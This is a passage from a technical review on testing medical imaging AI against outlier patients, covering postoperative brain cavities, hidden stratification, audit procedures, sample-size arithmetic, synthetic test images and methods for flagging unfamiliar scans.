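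A cavity counted as found if the outline overlapped it at all. By a stricter standard, a Dice score above 0.5, MELD-PostOp succeeded in 128 of the 137 patients (93%) and Epic-CHOP in 99 (72%). The two cavities that MELD-PostOp missed entirely were small, at 1.0 and 2.3 ml. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that Epic-CHOP and ResectVol aim to outline the tissue that was removed, not the cavity that remains, which probably lowers their Dice scores. The comparison also used an older version of ResectVol. Its developers have since released a neural network, which Casseb, de Campos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fully automated three‐dimensional deep learning‐based magnetic resonance imaging segmentation of brain cavities*.

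The researchers excluded patients from the test if they had undergone disconnection surgery, laser ablation or thermocoagulation (the last two destroy tissue with heat). They did not evaluate scans taken during surgery or soon after it, when bleeding and swelling are greatest. They also had no record of which patients had had more than one operation. Two of the test centres were new to the model, but both belong to the consortium that built it, so nobody outside the consortium has yet checked the results.

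### What training on operated patients repairs

The development of MELD-PostOp provides fairly direct evidence that training on more postoperative scans helps. Seo and colleagues first trained a prototype on 285 patients and used it to outline cavities in 680 more. Reviewers rejected 86 of those outlines, which had a median Dice score of 0.02 against the corrected versions. The final model, with the same design and 965 training patients, scored 0.65 on the same 86 scans. That gain may be partly inflated because the final training set included the corrected scans.

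More data reduced the model's errors on these 86 scans of difficult cavities, but its score on them was still well below the 0.85 it achieved on its test set.

Training almost entirely on operated patients can also cause the opposite error, in which a network marks a cavity that does not exist. This is the same problem as organ hallucination. About 90% of the sessions in Bouget and colleagues' cavity dataset showed a cavity, and their network marked a cavity in roughly three quarters of the patients whose reference outlines contained none. The true error rate may be lower, because at least one of the apparent errors was probably an old cavity that the annotators had not marked. Bouget and colleagues attribute the errors to the shortage of training patients without a cavity.

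Old cavities can also cause errors when a patient returns for a second operation, because the reporting system treats the new scan as preoperative and uses models that were not trained to recognise cavities. The dead or fluid-filled centre of a tumour can look much like a cavity on a contrast-enhanced scan, so the system may report the wrong tumour volume. A hospital would have to enter the earlier operation into the software, or use a model trained on scans taken before repeat operations.

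### Patients after hemispherectomy

A search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found no test of brain segmentation on patients who had had a hemispherectomy. The search would have missed most preprints and some conference papers, so a small test may exist. MELD-PostOp's results cannot substitute for such a test, because its patients had lost a lesion or a lobe and its developers excluded patients who had disconnection surgery.

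Pollak and colleagues come closest. They suggest that researchers interested in only one hemisphere could mask the other, but they report no measurements of how well this works. Their patients included some with Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that usually damages one hemisphere and that surgeons sometimes treat with hemispherectomy. Pollak and colleagues do not report separately how the method performed on these patients.

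Masking the missing half might work well, because the voxels of the remaining half would stay unchanged and the software would discard every label on the inpainted side. It could fail if the remaining half had shifted across the midline, since the network was trained only on brains with two hemispheres in their usual places. Without inpainting, ordinary software might label shifted tissue as part of the missing half, as abdominal models do with missing organs. These predictions are untested.

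Disconnection surgery would cause a different problem because it leaves much of the tissue in place. Software could correctly label the hippocampus on that side and report its volume, but a doctor who did not know about the operation could not tell from that number that the hippocampus was no longer connected to the rest of the brain.

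## How to test for outliers, with real and constructed cases

To fill a gap like the one for hemispherectomy, a developer would have to find enough of these patients, decide what counts as a failure and report their results separately. A single average over a large test set could hide poor results on them. Suppose a model averages a Dice score of 0.95 on 990 ordinary patients and 0.30 on ten outlier patients. Its overall average is 0.9435. If it scored zero on all ten outliers, the average would still be 0.9405.

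### One patient behind a good average

In *Toward Detecting and Addressing Corner Cases* (2023), Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues at the University of Augsburg describe a real case from a public collection of heart MRI scans. They trained a network to outline the heart's two main chambers (the ventricles) and the muscle around the left one, then looked at each validation patient separately and found one who stood out.

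| Structure | Average Dice, all validation patients | Dice, one patient | Same patient, another saved copy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle | 0.912 | 0.352 | 0.798 |
| Right ventricle | 0.833 | 0.201 | 0.662 |
| Heart muscle | 0.848 | 0.441 | 0.822 |

In four of this patient's eight slices, the network labelled the left ventricle as muscle and the muscle as right ventricle, an arrangement that no human heart has. A cardiac imaging specialist noticed that the patient had prominent papillary muscles, which project into the left ventricle, and that few other patients in the collection did. The researchers think this may explain the error but say that confirming it would require larger datasets.

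The researchers found the patient with an algorithm called ECOD, which treats the three Dice scores as one point and flags points in the far tails of the distribution. With scores this low, sorting the patients from worst to best would have been enough. Both methods need reference outlines, so they can only find failures among patients whose scans have already been collected and labelled. When the researchers repeated this on chest X-rays, the average Dice score for the lungs was 0.955 across 40 patients, and ECOD flagged one patient with a visibly poor outline.

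The last column of the table comes from a different point in the same training run. Developers save copies of a network as it trains and usually keep the one with the lowest average loss. Between two consecutive copies, this patient's score for the left ventricle changed by 0.72, although nothing in the average curves looked wrong. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Rajamani and colleagues switched to a copy that did better on this patient, and the averages also rose slightly. But they chose it by looking at this patient's scores, so it might not help another patient with the same anatomy.

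### Hidden stratification

Classification models have the same problem. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data in which one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. A model can then do badly on one kind without anyone noticing.

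Their first example is a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the cervical location and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, judging by these rates, roughly 60% of those the model missed.

The second example, a model for detecting pneumothorax, is more worrying. A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, which can make the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. The model's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the test images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, so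 the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

Rarity alone does not predict which groups a model will handle badly. One model had to sort limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. Only 11% of the images showed metal hardware, yet the AUC for that group was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease was far more common, at 43%, but had an AUC of 0.76. Poor labels are a likely cause, since only 60% of the images showing the disease were labelled abnormal. Testers can reasonably start with a list of rare conditions, but they have to measure performance on each group to know how the model handles it.

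### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, turn this kind of investigation into a procedure that a developer or a hospital can follow. It has five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, how it should improve care, and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. Mapping. They trace how a scan reaches the software and what happens to the result. They list the ways this could go wrong, then score each for severity and likelihood and, where useful, for how easily staff would detect it. The combined score, called a risk priority number, decides what to examine first.
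3. Collecting materials. They gather test data, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data and access to the model, or at least a way to run new cases through it.
4. Testing. They review individual errors for common features, compare results between groups of patients, and try difficult cases chosen or constructed to make the software fail.
5. Reflection. They decide whether to keep using the software, restrict it, add human checks, ask for retraining or withdraw it, and they set a date for the next audit.

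An audit of a hip-fracture detector shows how the stages work together. While reviewing the detector's errors, the auditors saw many patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease or a deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint). They then labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset, including those the detector had read correctly. The detector's error rate was 50% on the abnormal hips and 2.5% overall. Reviewing only the errors would have shown that abnormal bones were common among them, but not how often the detector misread abnormal hips.

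Liu and colleagues treat such findings as leads and recommend confirming each one in a sample large enough to settle it, because small groups give imprecise results and anyone who compares enough groups will find a difference by chance. They also warn against reading the risk priority number as a measure of safety, because the scores are subjective and two teams may rank the same risks differently. The audit is a proposal with worked examples, and they leave open who should carry it out, since few hospital staff have both the clinical and the technical skills.

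### A test plan for a kidney tool

Suppose a hospital wants to test software that outlines the kidneys on CT and reports their volume. The testers begin by stating which patients the software is for. "Adults having an abdominal CT scan" includes people who have lost a kidney. "Adults with two kidneys and no earlier kidney surgery" excludes them, but this wording is acceptable only if somebody can reliably keep excluded patients' scans away from the software.

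Next they ask surgeons and radiologists which patients look different. A urologist might name patients who have lost all or part of a kidney and those with a transplanted kidney in the pelvis or a surgically reconstructed kidney. A radiologist might add horseshoe kidneys, kidneys enlarged by dozens of cysts, kidneys swollen by blocked urine, and tumours wider than 10 cm. The group can then rank the list by likely harm and frequency, as in the audit.

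To find the cases, the testers search the hospital's operation codes for kidney removal and keep scans taken after the operation. Codes miss operations at other hospitals and people born with one kidney, so the testers also search radiology reports for phrases such as "absent left kidney". Somebody then looks at each scan to confirm the finding. Several rules keep the sample honest:

- Take every eligible patient from a fixed period instead of picking memorable ones.
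- Use one scan per patient, because five scans of one person are not five independent tests.
- Leave out anyone whose scan the developer used for training.
- Count a scan as a failure if the software crashes or returns nothing.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises keeping the information that identifies each group with the test data, because nobody can report results for each group separately without it.

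The testers should then define a failure by the harm it could do, before they see any output. If surgeons use the volume to decide whether a patient can safely lose kidney tissue, a failure might be a total volume that is wrong by more than 15%. In radiotherapy, it might be an outline that puts a dose on the wrong side of its limit. Under either rule, a false kidney of 20 voxels would pass and a full-size one would usually fail, whereas the standard scoring of absent organs gives both a zero. The 15% is an illustration, and the surgeons who use the volume should set the actual threshold.

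Finally, the testers report each group separately, with the uncertainty. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, makes the same request of researchers in that field, who often give only an overall AUC. The results for the kidney tool might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Group | Patients | Failures | Observed failure rate | Highest rate the result leaves open (95% confidence) |
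|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kidneys, no surgery | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| One kidney removed | 59 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Part of a kidney removed | 59 | 4 | 6.8% | 15% |
| Horseshoe kidney | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |

The overall failure rate is 7 in 428, or 1.6%, which would not alert anyone to the problem in the third row. The second and fourth rows both have an observed failure rate of zero, but they differ in the last column. Ten patients are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four for horseshoe kidneys.

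Groups also overlap, which makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* compared groups of mammograms while adjusting for their other characteristics. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses. In the kidney test, people who have had part of a kidney removed may also be older and have more cysts, so the testers would need to record those features before attributing a failure to the surgery.

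### How many patients a test needs

The 59 in the table is calculated as follows. If the software fails on a share p of some group, the chance of no failures in n randomly chosen patients from that group is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, that chance is 0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1% with 58 patients and 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% with 59. After 59 patients without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. When there are no failures in n patients, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 ÷ n.

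Luo and colleagues had 22 patients who had lost part of an organ. Even if a model had handled all 22 without a failure, the result would only exclude failure rates above about 13%, at 95% confidence. To exclude rates above 1%, a tester would need 299 patients without a failure.

Collecting 59 outliers by scanning unselected patients takes a long time. About 3.7% of UK Biobank participants have no gallbladder, so finding 59 such people would take about 1,600 scans on average. Because the number found varies by chance, a tester would need about 2,000 scans to be 95% sure of reaching 59. For a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000, the average is 59,000 scans. A targeted search is much faster. The surgeons in KiTS19 removed a whole kidney from 112 of 300 patients, so follow-up scans of those patients could supply almost twice as many outliers as needed.

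A rule that allows no failures is strict, because software with a true failure rate of 1% would fail at least once in 59 patients about 45% of the time. One failure in 93 patients, or two in 124, also puts the rate below 5% with 95% confidence, provided the testers choose the number of patients beforehand rather than adding more until the result looks good.

Far fewer patients are needed to expose a serious problem. If the software fails on half of all patients with one kidney, there is a 97% chance that it will fail on at least one of the first five. A small hospital that could never collect 59 cases should still test the software on the five it has.

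All these figures assume that the tested patients are a random sample of the group. Testing 59 people operated on by one surgical team provides little evidence about how the AI handles another team's methods. The figures also assume that the whole group shares one failure rate, which may not be true across left and right kidneys. Rickmann and colleagues found very different rates of false kidneys on the two sides, although in only six people.

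### Simulated brain surgery

If real patients are too scarce, a developer can construct cases. The main advantage is that the developer can then test the same model on the same person with and without the abnormality. Real patients with and without it usually also differ in age, scanner and illness.

Pérez-García, Dorent and colleagues (2021), in *A self-supervised learning strategy for postoperative brain cavity segmentation simulating resections*, turned 1,813 MRI scans of people who had not had brain surgery into imitations of scans taken after it. For each scan, their program:

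1. made a ball with an irregular surface, then stretched and rotated it
2. centred it on a random point in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) of one hemisphere
3. cut off any part that reached the other hemisphere, the brainstem, the cerebellum or the outside of the brain
4. filled the rest with random values that matched the fluid in that person's ventricles, and softened the edge.

Because the program creates each cavity, its exact location is known and nobody has to draw outlines. The researchers trained a network on the simulated scans and tested it on real cavities from 205 patients in four datasets. The simulations were evidently realistic enough to learn from, since the network's median Dice scores were between 0.75 and 0.82. After fine-tuning on real, labelled cavities, the scores were between 0.80 and 0.89, compared with 0.84 between human annotators in the group's earlier study.

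The simulated cavities did not fully substitute for real ones, however. This work led to RESSEG, which did badly outside the temporal lobe in Seo and colleagues' comparison, even though the simulated cavities it was trained on could be anywhere in the cortex. Perhaps real cavities outside the temporal lobe differ more from the simulated ones, or perhaps fine-tuning on mostly temporal-lobe surgery undid some of the benefit.

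The same program could produce test cases. A developer would take a scan with trusted labels, add a cavity and check whether the model's labels for the untouched brain change. This test would be easier than a real case because the simulation leaves the surrounding brain in place and fills the cavity with clean fluid instead of air or blood. To simulate a hemispherectomy, the developer could enlarge the cavity until it filled one side of the brain, but this would not reproduce the shift of the remaining half across the midline.

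### Edited chest X-rays

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) constructs test cases by editing chest X-rays to fit a written description. It uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. A user marks one region to edit and another to keep. As the model removes noise from the X-ray, it follows the description only inside the edit region, and after every step the program restores the original content of the keep region. The rest of the image can adjust slightly so that no seam appears.

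Most people with a chest drain have a pneumothorax, so a model asked to erase the pneumothorax tends to erase the drain too. Marking the drain as a keep region prevents this and produces images of a rare kind of patient, one with a drain and no pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such cases, and editing produced 628.

The researchers tested two models on each task. One was trained on a narrow dataset and had a suspected weakness, and the other was trained on data that should have reduced that weakness.

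| Edit | Measure | Narrowly trained model, real → edited | Better-trained model, real → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove signs of COVID-19, keep the hospital's markings | Accuracy | 99.1% → 5.5% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Remove pneumothorax, keep the drain | Accuracy | 93.3% → 17.9% | 93.7% → 81.7% |
| Add fluid in the lungs | Dice, lungs | 0.974 → 0.938 | 0.955 → 0.939 |
| Add a pacemaker | Dice, lungs | 0.974 → 0.850 | 0.955 → 0.873 |
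| Add consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | Dice, lungs | 0.974 → 0.859 | 0.955 → 0.881 |

In the first row, all the training images with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it came from another. The narrowly trained model had learned to recognise the source, for example from the letters that mark left and right, so it kept reporting COVID-19 after signs of the disease were removed from the images. The accuracies before and after editing are not strictly comparable, because the real test sets mixed positive and negative images, while the edited images were all negative. Still, at 5.5% accuracy, the model was wrong about nearly every edited image.

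The last three rows are more relevant to outlier patients because they involve changes to what is inside the chest. The narrowly trained model, whose training images came mostly from healthy people, drew the lung's edge around the pacemaker instead of through it.

RadEdit cannot yet produce every kind of outlier. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test lung outlines in people with an enlarged heart, because a bigger heart moves the edge of the lung and would make the original reference outline wrong. Editing a kidney out of a CT scan would raise the same problem in three dimensions, since the bowel and liver can move into the gap.

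### Synthetic tumours

Tumours are easier to add because much of the surrounding anatomy can stay in place. *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that inserts tumours into CT scans of healthy livers. It picks a spot away from large blood vessels, fills a distorted ellipsoid with smoothed random noise slightly darker than liver, and blurs the edge. It can also push the surrounding tissue outwards, and brighten the rim to imitate the capsule around some tumours.

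The researchers then varied one property of the tumours at a time and ran three public models, including nnU-Net, on the resulting scans. The models handled changes in shape, location and texture. They made more errors when a tumour had unusual brightness or was smaller or larger than those in their training data, which were up to 8.8 cm across. Because only the tumour's size changes while the rest of the scan stays the same, this is close to a clean test of the effect of size, which studies of real patients have not provided. The results support the idea that size relative to the training data matters, at least for simple artificial tumours.

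To check realism, Hu and colleagues showed two medical professionals 20 scans with real tumours and 30 with synthetic ones. The less experienced reader judged 49 scans and was right about only 13, which the researchers count as success. But this reader called 72% of the synthetic tumours real and only 25% of the real ones. Someone who saw no difference would have called both kinds real at the same rate, so the two kinds probably did look different, and the reader guessed wrongly which was which. The senior reader called 10 of 12 real tumours real and recognised 12 of 19 synthetic ones, leaving the other 19 scans undecided. The researchers also applied some finishing steps only to the images in this experiment, so the results may not apply to every image the program makes.

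*FreeTumor* (2025) reports a larger check, covering tumours of the liver, pancreas, kidney and lung. Thirteen radiologists judged the images and explained their decisions. In one example, ten mistook a synthetic tumour for a real one. The comments from those who weren't fooled are probably more useful to a tester than the score, because they identify what is wrong with an image.

### Failures caused by the generator

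A model can fail on a constructed scan because the patient is unusual or because the image is wrong. If testers can't tell which, they are testing the generator as much as the model. Pérez-García and colleagues edited images to add fluid to the lungs, using both an older method, LANCE, and their own, RadEdit. The better-trained model's Dice score fell from 0.955 to 0.789 on the LANCE images, but only to 0.939 on the RadEdit images. LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs, so the reference outlines no longer fitted, and most of the apparent failure came from the editing.

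Tumour generators make mistakes too. *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) shows synthetic tumours shaped like sickles in the liver and pancreas, and one that matches the kidney's outline exactly. Real solid tumours tend to grow into round lumps. *Optimizing Synthetic Data for Enhanced Pancreatic Tumor Segmentation* (2024) warns of abrupt edges where the generated region stops. *SynBT* (2025), which adds tumours to breast MRI, reports limited control over their texture and leaves a numerical check of image quality to future work.

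An abrupt edge might also make a tumour easier to find, so passing a test can be as misleading as failing it. In *Synthetic Tumors Make AI Segment Tumors Better* (2022), a model trained on synthetic liver tumours found 55 of 76 real tumours smaller than 10 mm, while a model trained on real tumours found 65. The small synthetic tumours evidently differed from real ones in some way. Training on synthetic tumours from Hu and colleagues' later version worked better at this size than training on real tumours, so generators can improve, but each needs its own check.

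Testers can do a lot to separate the effects of narrow training from those of faulty editing. They can run a second, better-trained model on the same edited images, as in RadEdit. If that model copes, the images can't be hopelessly unrealistic. With pacemakers, both models did worse, by 0.124 and 0.082. If all of the smaller drop came from faulty editing, and faulty editing hurt both models equally, about 0.04 of the larger drop would be due to narrow training. Testers could also try a sham edit, in which the generator replaces a patch of healthy liver with more healthy liver. A model that marked a tumour there would be reacting to the editing itself. Radiologists should also look at every image on which the model fails, without knowing what the model did, and discard those that could not show a real patient.

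A failure that remains after these checks is informative even though the patient doesn't exist. If a radiologist can easily outline the lungs around an added pacemaker and the model can't, the model has a weakness that real patients with pacemakers could expose. Sometimes real data already suggest the same weakness. The chest drains that misled the model in RadEdit are the same feature that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in real X-rays.

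However, the constructed cases can't provide a failure rate for hospital patients, because the rate among 628 edited images depends on which images the researchers chose to edit and how they edited them. For the same reason, constructed cases can't count towards the 59 patients. They are most useful for deciding which real patients to look for first.

### Outliers nobody listed

The test plan depends on experts naming the right groups, and they will miss some. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a new treatment can make any list out of date by leaving marks on scans that nobody has seen before. Hospital records don't solve this problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail often don't match the information that developers have, such as age, sex and scanner. For example, a record might include a patient's age but no description of their papillary muscles.

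One remedy is to start with the model's errors and look for what the affected patients have in common, as the hip-fracture auditors did. This depends on a person recognising a pattern, and a very rare group may account for only one or two errors.

A computer can help by sorting cases into clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by the numbers a network computes just before its final answer, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference a radiologist would soon notice. Clustering was almost no help with metal hardware in limb X-rays, where the shares were 29% and 26%.

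*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help with its task, so the internal numbers used for clustering may no longer contain the feature that causes the errors. If a network has learned to treat one kidney and two kidneys alike, clustering those numbers may not separate patients with one kidney from patients with two. The paper also warns that measuring a scan's distance from the training data catches stark outliers but can miss subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images.

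Checking a random sample of ordinary patients gives some protection against outliers without requiring a list of them. If clinicians check the kidney tool's output on 1,000 consecutive scans and find no serious failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 0.3% of its patients, including every kind of outlier, as long as its patients stay much the same. But this limit applies to all patients together, so the tool could still fail on everyone with a rare condition. If the condition affects 1 in 1,000 patients, there is a 37% chance that the sample will include nobody who has it.

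## Experiments on warning of unfamiliar scans

Even careful testing will miss some kinds of outlier, so researchers have also developed programs that check each scan as it arrives. Such a program gives the scan a confidence score. If the score meets a threshold chosen by the hospital, the model's output goes on to the next step, such as radiotherapy planning. Otherwise, a person takes over. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) calls this task failure detection.

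### How the scores work

The program has to calculate its score without a reference outline. The simplest method uses the segmentation model's own probabilities. For each voxel, the network produces a logit for every class, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability the network gives for a voxel. With logits of 2 for tumour and 1 for healthy tissue, it is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.73. Averaging it over all voxels gives a score for the scan. This takes almost no extra computing, but the network can also be confident on an unfamiliar scan.

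Averaging confidence can also mislead. As Zenk and colleagues note, networks are often uncertain at the edge of a structure, so a large structure can lower the average just by having more edge. A spherical tumour 10 cm across has about 11 times the surface area of one 3 cm across. But if the model misses the large tumour completely, it draws no edge, and the average confidence may stay high.

A second method compares the outlines from an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained from different random starting values. For M networks, the score is the average Dice score over all pairs:

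confidence = sum of the pairwise Dice scores ÷ [M × (M − 1) ÷ 2]

Suppose five networks outline the kidneys of the woman whose left kidney was removed. All five outline the right kidney perfectly, but three also draw the same false left kidney, equal in size to the right one. Four of the ten pairs of networks agree completely and six have a Dice score of 0.67, so the confidence, which is the average over all pairs, is 0.80. If all five draw the same false kidney, the confidence is 1 and there is no warning. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off.

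The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a scan looks inside the network. The middle layers turn each scan into a long list of numbers called features. If z is the list for a new scan, μ is the average list for the training scans, and Σ is a table of how the features vary together (the covariance matrix), the score is

D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose two features respond to the size of the left and right kidneys. In the training scans, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A person with two large kidneys has feature values of 2 and 2 and gets a D of 4.2. A person with a small left kidney and a large right one has values of −2 and 2 and gets a D of 80. Both are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the second combination is much rarer. The method can flag the second person only if the network has features that respond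 to kidney size.

Another approach uses a generative model, which learns to produce images like the training scans. The program searches for the closest match the generator can make to a new scan, then measures the remaining difference. One common measure is the mean squared error, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the scan and x̂ᵢ is its brightness in the match:

error = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

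A developer who already has some unfamiliar scans can instead train a classifier to distinguish their features from those of ordinary scans. One suitable classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data. If hₜ(z) is tree t's estimate of the probability that a scan is unfamiliar, the forest's score is

score = (1/T) × [h₁(z) + … + h_T(z)]

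### Scans from other hospitals and of other diseases

In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), González, Gotkowski and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on 160 CT scans to outline lung damage from COVID-19. Its outlines were much worse on 70 scans from two other public collections. The damage often appears in scattered patches, so even a trained radiologist may not notice a wrong outline straight away.

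The researchers set each method's threshold so that 95% of the training scans passed, then counted how many of the 70 unfamiliar scans also passed. Maximum softmax missed 84% of the unfamiliar scans, Monte Carlo dropout missed 79%, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 4%.

But the Mahalanobis method also raised more false alarms than intended. The published error rates imply that it flagged about five of 39 new scans from the original collection, or 13%, when the threshold was meant to flag 5%. With a different network design, the best version of the method missed none of the unfamiliar scans but flagged roughly three quarters of the ordinary ones. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using scans that the network had not trained on.

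The warnings did not match the quality of the outlines very well either. The method flagged many unfamiliar scans that the model had outlined adequately. It also missed poor outlines on ordinary scans where the lesions were small or unlike those in the training set. Another test included 50 patients with COVID-19 and 50 with other conditions at the researchers' own hospital. The outlines were much worse for the patients with other conditions, but the warning scores were similar for both groups.

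Most of these test cases differed in hospital, disease or organ. The 50 patients with other conditions included some with lung cancer or metastases, but González and colleagues do not report separate results for them. In the test closest to anatomical shift, a program stretched, rotated and moved the 39 ordinary scans, and the method missed 24% of the altered scans. Stretching a whole scan changes the size of organs, but it doesn't remove any or change what surrounds them.

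*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) tested a random forest called RF-Deep on a model that outlines lung cancers. RF-Deep takes features from blocks around each region the model has marked as tumour, instead of from the whole scan. The table shows how many unfamiliar scans each method missed when 95% of ordinary lung-cancer scans passed without a warning.

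| Unfamiliar scans | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clots in the lung (pulmonary embolism) | 38% | 45% | 15% |
| Chest, patients without COVID-19 | 49% | 59% | 26% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 23% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 34% | 3% | 0% |

The Mahalanobis distance did well on scans of the abdomen but was the worst of the three on other chest diseases. It used the same network features as RF-Deep, so the difference between the two methods came from RF-Deep's training on examples of unfamiliar scans. Trained on only 20 ordinary and 20 unfamiliar scans, RF-Deep told the two kinds apart with an average AUC above 0.90.

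RF-Deep also worked on two groups it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.95 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.97 for patients with breast cancer. However, it was less reliable when the segmentation model had marked only a small region. Among pulmonary embolism scans with less than 4.3 ml marked, a version that combined forests trained on different groups missed 69%. RF-Deep might also miss the scan of the man with the 10 cm tumour if the segmentation model outlined only a fragment of the tumour, but the blocks RF-Deep examines are 12.8 cm wide, so they would probably include much of it.

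If the model marks nothing, RF-Deep has no region to examine. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest flagging every such scan, because the model left fewer than three of 98 ordinary scans unmarked, compared with 10% of the pulmonary embolism scans and about a third of each of the other three groups in the table. This rule would catch a 10 cm tumour that the model missed completely, if the hospital used the model only for patients known to have lung cancer. It would be useless in screening, where an empty output is usually correct because most people have no tumour.

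Changes in imaging can also cause false alarms. The researchers grouped the ordinary scans by reconstruction setting, which controls how sharp or smooth a CT image looks, and left one group at a time out of RF-Deep's training. RF-Deep then wrongly flagged about 44% of the scans in one group, but fewer than 5% in each of the other two. The researchers suspect that other differences between the groups contributed.

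The unfamiliar scans in this study showed other diseases or organs. None of the groups consisted of lung-cancer patients with unusually large tumours or earlier lung surgery.

### Abnormal livers and rare tumours

Woodland and colleagues trained a generative model on 3,234 liver CT scans from 456 patients. They wanted to detect scans like the ones an earlier liver model had failed on, which showed a stent and ascites. Their best measure of the difference between a scan and the generative model's reconstruction of it was the Wasserstein distance, which compares the number of pixels at each brightness and ignores their positions.

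This worked well for images of other body regions, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC was only 0.70 for livers with needles in them and 0.66 for patients with ascites. The generator could not reproduce the needles or the fluid, so the images contained evidence that something was unusual. The overall score probably changed little because the rest of each image looked normal. With mean squared error, the AUC for ascites was 0.50, no better than guessing.

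People with ascites are real outlier patients, but the 150 test images came from only three scans. Woodland and colleagues also measured only how well the scores separated unusual from ordinary images, not whether a segmentation model failed on the high-scoring images.

The tests by Yuan and colleagues included many more outlier patients, namely the 171 people with rare pancreatic or liver conditions whom they had set aside. Their method, MaxQuery, trains a segmentation network to learn 32 lists of features, called cluster centres, that are typical of the background, the organ or common tumours. If p is the feature list for a voxel and c₁ to c₃₂ are the centres, the voxel's anomaly score is

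A = −max(c₁·p, c₂·p, …, c₃₂·p)

Each product measures how similar the voxel is to one centre. The score is high when the voxel resembles none of them.

MaxQuery uses these similarities before any softmax step, because softmax can make an unfamiliar voxel score higher than a familiar one. In a simplified example with two centres, a familiar voxel might have a similarity of 10 to both, while an unfamiliar one has similarities of 2 and −3. Softmax gives the familiar voxel a maximum probability of 0.50 and the unfamiliar one 0.99. The largest raw similarities, 10 and 2, correctly rank the familiar voxel higher.

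The researchers scored each patient by averaging the anomaly scores over the region that the network had marked as tumour. MaxQuery's AUC was 0.78 for the pancreas and 0.69 for the liver, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for maximum softmax. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.34 for the liver, worse than guessing. MaxQuery was the best method tested, but in about three comparisons out of ten, a patient with a common liver tumour would get a higher anomaly score than one with a rare tumour. None of the scans were taken after treatment, so the results don't show how MaxQuery would perform on patients who have had surgery.

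| Study and method | AUC, other body regions | AUC, other diseases in the same region | AUC, closest cases to outlier patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | 0.96–0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 (stretched, rotated and moved scans) |
| Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, RF-Deep | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| Woodland and colleagues, generative model | 0.91–0.99 | – | 0.66 (ascites), 0.70 (needles) |
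| Yuan and colleagues, MaxQuery | – | – | 0.69 (liver), 0.78 (pancreas) |

The studies used different models and scans, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. In every study that included scans of other body regions, the method did best on those scans, but a person could easily spot that a scan showed the wrong region. The table has no results specifically for patients who had lost an organ or whose tumours were larger than any in the training set. A hospital could run a warning method on the patients it had collected for its own test plan and count how many of the model's failures the method flagged.

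### When unfamiliar scans are outlined well

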